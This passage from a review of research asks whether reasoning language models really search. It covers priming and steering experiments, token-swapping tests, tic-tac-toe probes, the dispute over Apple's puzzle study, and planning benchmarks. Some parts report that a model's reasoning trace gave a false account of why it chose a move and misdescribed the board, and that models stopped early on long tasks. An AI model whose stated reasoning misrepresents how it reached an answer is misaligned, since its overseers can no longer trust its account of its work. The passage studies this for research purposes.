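To separate these possibilities, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had this training. They also test checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and vary the examples a model sees before reinforcement learning begins.

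### Habits that came before the training

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. At about step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%. Llama reached only about 30%.

To find out why, they counted four behaviours in the traces. The examples here are invented:

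| Behaviour | What the model does | Example with the target 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against the goal | "That makes 22, not 24." |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach and tries another | "This won't work. Back to the start." |
| Subgoal setting | Aims for a useful intermediate result | "First I'll try to make 48." |
| Backward chaining | Works from the goal to the starting numbers | "24 is 48 / 2, so I need a 48 and a 2." |

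Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. This matters because training can only reinforce what a model already does in some of its successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks can't be rewarded for backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama by briefly training it on example traces before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to show chosen behaviours. When primed with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. When primed with empty traces, or with traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, it stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help.

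When the examples showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two less common. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of the two behaviours that had declined, the model kept using that behaviour.

The priming also worked when the text contained no Countdown puzzles. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages rewritten to contain the behaviours, and it again matched Qwen. Training on pages with few of these behaviours helped little.

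### Good habits with wrong answers

One set of priming examples showed all four behaviours but contained only incorrect solutions. Llama learned just as well from these as from correct ones.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. To a sceptic, it suggests that the model needs only text that looks like reasoning, like the maze models that succeeded after training on irrelevant traces. Someone who thinks the model searches can reply that the four behaviours are parts of a search, and that placeholder text of the same length did not help.

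The reply is somewhat stronger, because a wrong final answer doesn't make a trace meaningless. A player who tries five combinations, correctly rejects each one and then gives up has still shown how to search. The swapped maze traces, by contrast, described a different maze from the one being solved. Llama also later trained on real puzzles, with rewards for right answers, so it could learn to use the habits properly.

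But the experiment measures how well a model learns after priming, not whether its later choices depend on its written checks. Priming a model with examples that contain false checks, such as "That makes 22, which is the target", would be a stricter test of whether the content of the checks matters.

### A debate inside the trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the learned habits simulate a conversation between speakers with different views, and that the disagreement helps the model find the answer. On 8,262 problems, self-questioning and changes of perspective appeared more often in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in those from ordinary models of the same families, even after adjusting for trace length.

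This is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning on R1, since its developers had first trained it on conversational examples. Kim and colleagues therefore trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown themselves. The reward was 90% for accuracy and 10% for correct formatting, with nothing for dialogue. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model increasingly asked itself questions and contradicted itself. Changes of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them.

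They also primed models with either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B scored 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues.

The advantage may not come from having several speakers, though. The example monologue that Kim and colleagues print goes straight to the answer, whereas a dialogue naturally includes objections and second attempts. Comparing dialogues with monologues that contain the same number of mistakes and corrections would show whether having several speakers helps. Without that comparison, the apparent debate may just be search written as dialogue.

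### Steering a model towards backtracking

Counting behaviours doesn't show what produces them inside the network. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, approached this by changing the activations of smaller models that had learned from R1's traces. GPT-4o marked where these models backtracked on 500 tasks, and the researchers calculated:

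v = (average activation where the model backtracks) − (average activation over all the traces)

The result, v, is a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with the behaviour. If activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) during backtracking and (1, 1) overall, the vector would be (2, 0). Adding it would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. On 50 new tasks, the models backtracked more when Venhoff and colleagues added the vector and less when they subtracted it.

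In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a direction exists before a model learns to reason. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model DeepSeek-AI made by training Llama on R1's outputs. They ran both models on the same traces and took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They then computed one vector from each model's activations.

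| Source of the vector | Effect on the base model | Effect on the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The base model therefore already represented something that the reasoning model uses to start backtracking, and training seems to have connected that representation to the new behaviour.

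Ward and colleagues could not say what the signal means. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "Wait", so it is probably more abstract than a preference for that word. It might represent a sense that something has gone wrong, but it is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and is sometimes missing where it does. They measured the effect by how often the model wrote "wait" and "hmm", which is only a rough guide to actual backtracking. They tested one reasoning model, trained by imitation rather than its own reinforcement learning, and they describe the result as an existence proof.

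Kim and colleagues steered the same reasoning model with a component of its activations that responds to surprise, as in "Oh!". Amplifying it raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The amplified model made about six more checks per trace and backtracked about once more, so it may have solved more puzzles simply because it tried and checked more combinations. Randomly chosen conversational components gave only about 4 percentage points more improvement than randomly chosen non-conversational ones, so the large gain is better evidence about surprise than about conversation in general.

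### Learning when to use an ability

If base models already contain the parts, activating those parts at the right moments should produce reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a hybrid model.

They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into between 5 and 15 kinds, according to the activations behind them. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model behave that way. The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The measure of success was:

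share of the gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On MATH-500, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%.

| Reasoning model | How it learned | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | MATH-500 | A further set of MATH problems |
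|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1 | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

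The four models trained by reinforcement learning alone averaged 76%. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the others, which matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four models trained purely by imitation averaged about 8%.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation can teach it a stronger model's methods. They concede that their vectors may have failed to capture what the imitating models do. If their conclusion is right, it affects much of the research on traces, because *Thought Anchors* and many similar studies used models trained on R1's outputs.

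The choice of vector mattered. In tests on two of the models, picking the kind of behaviour at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

The hybrid recovered less of the gap on harder problems than the 76% average. For the two larger models, it recovered only 49% to 60% on the two sets of MATH problems. The models also had only 2,048 tokens per answer, too few for the long traces that prompted this debate.

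"When" can also include most of what makes a search work. A model that can write "back to the start" but can't detect when a line has failed isn't searching effectively. To abandon 8 + 6 at the right moment, it has to evaluate that line somehow, and in the hybrid the trained model provides this evaluation. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning didn't create the separate skills, but the training may well have created or improved the evaluation that combines them into a search.

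### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also combined a base model with its trained version, but replaced tokens instead of steering. Qwen3-4B-Base generated each answer, and wherever its top-ranked next token differed from the trained model's, the program used the trained model's token. This replaced about 4% of tokens.

| How the model wrote its answers | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
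|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with its own preferred token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. "Alright" alone recovered 35%, although the word contains no mathematics, so some of the gain must come from prompting the model to write in a certain style. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the "Alright" cue to Qwen3's training data. A recent base model may already have learned from other models' reasoning traces, so an ability that existed before reinforcement learning didn't necessarily come from ordinary human writing.

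Writing style doesn't explain the rest. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but adding the word by rule more than halved the base model's accuracy. In another version of the test, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. These results show that the word alone isn't enough. They don't prove that the trained model's own pauses help, because a badly timed "Wait" can interrupt sound reasoning.

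Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words rather than expressions of doubt. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, content words made up about 75% of the borrowed tokens, and openings and pauses made up about 2%. Some of the pauses led to a useful check. For instance, after one answer reached a total of 809, the trained model's "Wait" introduced a check for double counting.

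The 4% figure understates the trained model's contribution. That model processed the whole text at every position, so each choice taken from it depended on that computation. Those choices also changed the text that followed, nearly doubling the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly does the latter, because base models catch up when they get enough attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

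P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 51.9% of the AIME problems and the base model 43.3%. With 256 attempts, the figures were 61.4% and 61.6%.

Success after that many attempts is a generous measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would answer about 23% of the problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Someone with the answer key also has to pick out the successful attempt, whereas a model that searches within one trace has to make that selection itself. If training improved only the model's evaluation of its own ideas, accuracy on the first attempt would rise while success over many attempts might hardly change. The pattern Yue and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the view that training taught the model to search.

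Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can add abilities. They invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic that were unlikely to appear in the models' earlier training. One combines three-letter codes by adding the letters' positions, starting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families practised only single operations, then attempted problems with two to five operations in a row.

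The researchers looked at problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and averaged about 60% success on that 22.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the jump to the way errors compound from step to step, as in Lu and colleagues' formula for wandering search.

If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.24% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70% raises the chain's to 16.8%. In the researchers' tests, the product of the step probabilities correlated with accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

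By the same arithmetic, whether an ability counts as "new" is partly a matter of definition. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The two sides would disagree about whether to call the trained model's success new or more likely, but both would have the facts right.

These problems require a sequence of correct steps but no choice between alternatives, so the gain isn't in search itself. The gain could still make search more useful, because look-ahead is more reliable when a model makes fewer errors along the way. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

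### What small models learned from tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on a game simple enough for a program to calculate the best move in each of its 5,478 possible positions. They rewarded correct formatting, legal moves and optimal moves. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of choosing a best move rose from 8.0% to 75.6%. The smaller Qwen model reached 42.1%, and Llama3.2-1B only 27.3%.

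The best model played competently but not perfectly. In positions with at least five legal moves, it chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal play. It lost 84 of 154 complete games, all to stronger models, although a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe.

Nagar and Tan used probes to find out what the best model represented before and after training. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

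| What the test looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| How far the game has progressed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Whether two boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The strategic situation includes threats that a player must block and guaranteed wins, which often depend on a fork (a move that creates two threats at once). The model represented these threats and wins only weakly, and this did not change when its accuracy rose sharply. It also relied on the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy fell to 50.3% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of symbols instead of describing it in words.

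A player who understood the board's symmetry would usually make corresponding moves on a position and its mirror image. The model did so in 56.7% of pairs from the symmetry groups it had trained on and 57.7% of other pairs. Some of these positions have several equally good moves, so even a perfect player might not match every time. Among pairs with only one best move on each board, the model's moves matched in 60.0% and 62.7% respectively. Ordinary mistakes probably explain many of the remaining mismatches, because the model found the best move in only about 62% of such positions. A player could also search without any concept of symmetry, by examining each board from scratch.

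The traces are more troubling, because one gave a false reason for a correct move. The model chose the centre square, which won immediately along the middle row, but its trace described a win along a diagonal that contained an opponent's piece.

Nagar and Tan also print a trace with an explicit plan, in which Player 2 takes one square, Player 1 has to block at the centre, and Player 2 wins. In fact, Player 1 already occupied the centre and was about to win whatever Player 2 did. Nagar and Tan note that the move was optimal even though the trace misdescribed the board, but both legal moves lost equally fast, so both counted as optimal. A correct move is no evidence of planning when every legal move is optimal, so any test that scores traces by their final moves should exclude such positions.

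The probes can't rule out a search in the text. Nagar and Tan took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and they acknowledge that this method would miss anything the model worked out during the trace. In a separate test, they copied activations from the point where the model gives its answer on one board into the same point on a slightly different board. When they did this near the end of the network, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. This locates the decision late in the network but doesn't show whether the trace contributed to it.

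Experiments on a game as small as tic-tac-toe can show that reinforcement learning can greatly raise accuracy without making strategic concepts any easier to find in a model, and that a trace can sound like planning while describing the wrong board. They can't establish how common these results are in larger models, because tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a network can do well by recognising patterns, and the reward did little to encourage these models to learn anything more demanding.

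## Testing on larger and unfamiliar problems

A network can do well at tic-tac-toe by recognising patterns, but this is much harder on larger problems. In Countdown, going from four numbers to six raises the number of ways to play from 3,888 to about 21 million. The search procedure stays the same, so a model that has learned it should be able to use it on the larger puzzle, at least until it runs out of room to write. A model that imitates solutions it has seen should do worse as the puzzles grow.

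Another way to test this is to rename the operations. If the rules called addition "blick" and subtraction "dax", every move would still lead to the same result, so a search would still work, but memories of similar puzzles would be harder to use.

Neither test is conclusive by itself. A model can fail on a larger puzzle for reasons unrelated to search, and it can succeed without searching. Four controls matter most:

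| Flaw in the test | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is too long to write out | A capable model appears to fail | Use puzzles whose solutions fit easily, or ask for a few moves at a time |
| The puzzle has no solution | A model that correctly says so appears to fail | Check beforehand that a solution exists |
| The model already knows the puzzle | Recall looks like search | Create new puzzles and rename the objects |
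| The model can run code | A program does the searching | Switch off the tools |

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave models four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
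| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

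On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, although the reasoning models reached zero at slightly larger sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which take 255.

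The traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then unexpectedly became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked the complete solutions that Claude tried in its reasoning traces. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the wrong solutions mostly came before the correct one, as one would expect from a search. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck to an early wrong one.

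When Shojaee and colleagues put a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising, because following a procedure should take less computation than discovering one. A model that has the algorithm doesn't need to search, so it must be failing to carry out the steps. If the same weakness caused the failures without the algorithm, those failures are weak evidence about whether the model can compare options.

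### What the critics objected to

Several critics blamed the length of the answers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes 10 tokens to write:

tokens needed ≈ 10 × (2^n − 1)

Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, and listing the moves for nine takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models stop early by choice, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems* quotes the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who noticed similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 when a puzzle required over 1,000 moves.

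But stopping early can't explain most of the failures. In a reply added to their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 needed for ten. A model that only stopped early would have produced a correct but incomplete list of moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled with four or more. They made mostly legal moves but often went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

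Another critic in *New Apple study* suggests instead that the traces are shorter because developers train models not to think for too long. This is plausible, since long traces cost money. The shortening is also ambiguous evidence about search, because a system that searches well might stop early too if it detected that it could not solve the puzzle.

Another objection is that small errors add up over many moves, as in Lu and colleagues' formula for wandering search. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that Shojaee and colleagues didn't compare their results with what such errors alone would produce. The comparison is easy to make for R1, which solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If every move is equally reliable, R1 got 99.3% of moves right. At that rate it would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles but only 3% of nine-disk puzzles,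 so a constant, low error rate can look like a sudden collapse.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 also collapsed at eight disks when they set its temperature to zero. But this setting removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and a model can still make mistakes without that randomness. Their better evidence is that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both. Khan and colleagues note that the paper gives no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much of this difference is due to chance.

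The most serious flaw was in River Crossing. Lawsen noticed that a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, so the models had failed at puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer, and they point out that most models were already failing with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but with a three-seat boat it struggled with four pairs and especially with five. More pairs don't necessarily make the puzzle harder. With four seats, one pair can take the others across a pair at a time and row back together after each trip, so the model only has to repeat a pattern. With five pairs and three seats, there are very few solutions and no such pattern to repeat.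 The smaller puzzle is therefore a better test of search, though the result with 100 pairs shows that the model can follow a rule for almost 200 moves.

The Tower of Hanoi has a similar problem. As Lawsen says, anyone who knows the rule can work out each next move without comparing options. He asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The models clearly know the method, but they could have recalled the program, since it is common in textbooks. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the checker accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so some models may have done unnecessary work.

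Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, even though River Crossing had far fewer possibilities to explore. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters, and suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. The difference fits retrieval better than a general search procedure, whose success should depend on the number of possibilities rather than on how often people have written about the puzzle.

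Khan and colleagues also object that the models couldn't run code. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the five-pair puzzle. They typically ran the search in a program, using breadth-first search, which examines every position reachable in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on.

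A puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four was too large for that approach. GPT-4o wrote out a plan and didn't notice that it was faulty. o4-mini simulated its first plan in Python, found that it failed, and switched to another that worked. This is a search in which the model proposes plans and Python evaluates them, although Khan and colleagues describe only this one case.

### Whether newer models still fail

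Sébastien Bubeck claims that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the fault. If he is right, much of this dispute is obsolete, but he wasn't reporting a new experiment. He told Quanta Magazine that "it would be interesting to revisit those results". Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' rerun can't show whether he is right, because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from another company.

Other evidence does show that newer models can handle much larger planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, compared language models with classical planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A classical planner reads a formal description of the objects, the possible actions and the goal. For example, the goal may be to move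 a package from Paris to London, and the actions may be loading a truck, driving it between connected cities and unloading it.

Corrêa and colleagues used eight kinds of problem, called domains, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in total. Some were large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of its length.

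| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with names obscured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | None |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
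| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | None |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so they are strong planners to compare against. Several of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. GPT-5's plan is longer than the shortest solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, so the collapse in Apple's experiment wasn't caused by a fixed limit on how many correct steps a model can write.

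The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
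| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto target squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models did especially well where the same actions repeat, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Once a model has found a routine for one sandwich, it can reuse that routine for the rest. In Sokoban, the player can't pull a box back out of a corner, so a careless early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Looking ahead matters more there, and the planner did better. Floortile fits this pattern less neatly, because it restricts the robots' movements, yet Gemini still came out slightly ahead.

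### What the obscured names reveal

Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, object and relationship with a random string. A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so this can't change its results. Every language model that had solved any tasks with the original names solved fewer with the random strings, so the models must be using the meanings in some way.

This doesn't imply that the rest of their work is retrieval, because meaningful names can help a real search. Someone who reads "spanner" and "nut" knows at once which actions are worth trying, but with random strings they would have to work it out from the rules. Random strings may also be harder to keep track of. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

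A small drop doesn't prove that a model searches, either, because the model may still recognise the domain despite the random strings. Gemini consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. It identified Sokoban, for instance, because something was pushing objects around a grid.

With the names obscured, Gemini's total fell by 7 from 104 in the domains it recognised and by 7 from 141 in the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. Chance could account for part of these small changes, since Gemini had only one attempt per task and solved four more Transport tasks with the names obscured.

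A model can apply a familiar method without naming the domain. Corrêa and colleagues found in Gemini's reasoning text that it often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This method always works and requires hardly any look-ahead. Renaming the blocks can't rule out such methods, because it leaves the structure of the problem unchanged. Google describes the reasoning text as a summary, so Gemini may have considered options that don't appear in it.

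Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks from domains that have been public for years. A harder test would use new domains with invented rules and no standard method for solving them.

The language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. The language models also can't guarantee a valid plan.

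A trace of 65,536 tokens has room for a few thousand moves at most, far too few to explore a large planning problem exhaustively. As in the Countdown puzzle, a model that solves such a problem must have narrowed the options first. The number of solved tasks can't show whether it did so by evaluating the options well or by remembering a method.

### When a longer trace makes things worse

The simple form of the test assumes that a model with a working search procedure will cope with longer problems. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (*Boule or Baguette?*, 2026) found that this assumption can fail even when the training traces are genuine searches. They created a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "if". A model had to decide whether each statement was true or false.

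Tong and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, some to write a proof before answering and others to answer directly. For each statement, a program had written the proof by depth-first search, following one line until it failed and then going back to try the next. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

Traces generally helped when the statements varied widely and the proofs were fairly short, especially in larger models. Models that answered directly did better when the statements were all alike and the proofs were long. The largest gap, about 50 percentage points, was on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Proofs of these statements can be exponentially long.

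The models with traces often never finished writing on these problems, but they gave fewer wrong answers of either kind, so they didn't generally reason worse. The direct models may also have succeeded without working through the logic. With only two possible answers and a narrow family of statements, a model may learn some simple feature that usually goes with "true".

Tong and colleagues also analysed a simpler task with much smaller networks, which had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. If H is the width of the network and D the longest chain it can learn, they found:

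without a trace, D grows in proportion to H

with a trace, D grows in proportion to √H

Doubling a network's width doubles the length it can handle when it answers directly, but raises that length only about 1.4 times when it writes a reasoning trace. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, explains that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. But when chains came from many separate branches, networks with traces still did well on longer distances than they had trained on, while networks that answered directly did not.

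Failure on longer problems is weak evidence that a model never learned to search, because the text of a search grows with the problem and the model may lose track of it or run out of room. But Tong and colleagues' models learned by copying fixed proofs, not through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write shorter proofs or to stop in time.

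### New mathematics as evidence

An open research problem offers the strongest control against memorised answers, because no solution exists for a model to remember. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart:

u(n) = the largest possible number of such pairs among n points in a plane

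Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best construction before 2026 used a rescaled grid and gave

n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. The model disproved this by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least

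n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. That sounds tiny, but it means that the exponent no longer sinks to 1.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, which corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but had not connected with this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

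The result counts against simple recall because the proof is new and because most experts believed the opposite of what it shows. A model that gave the answer its training data made most likely would have supported the conjecture. Even if the model assembled the proof from remembered pieces, as Kambhampati thinks, it had to select pieces that fit.

The proof can't show how the model made that selection. The model may have written down many constructions and rejected all but one, or it may have connected the two fields in its activations before the idea appeared in the text, then used the trace mainly to work out the details. The finished proof would look the same either way, because it would leave out failed attempts, as mathematicians' proofs do.

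OpenAI used a general-purpose model and did not set up a program around it to search through proof strategies, so such a program can't explain the result. But OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and people chose which problems to try and which result to announce. Because of this selection, one success is weak evidence of how reliably the model finds such ideas, though the proof is no less original.

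OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the trace, so readers can't count the model's dead ends or assume that the remaining ideas appear in the order they influenced the model. With the full trace, researchers could resample from just before the decisive idea. If the idea nearly always came back, the earlier text or the problem probably led to it, whereas if it rarely came back, luck played a larger part.

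A new proof is harder to interpret when the model has help. A mathematician who guides the model from one approach to another makes some of the choices for it. If the model can run a program that checks each step of its proof, some of the evaluation happens outside the trace.

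## Testing whether the search is aimed at an outcome

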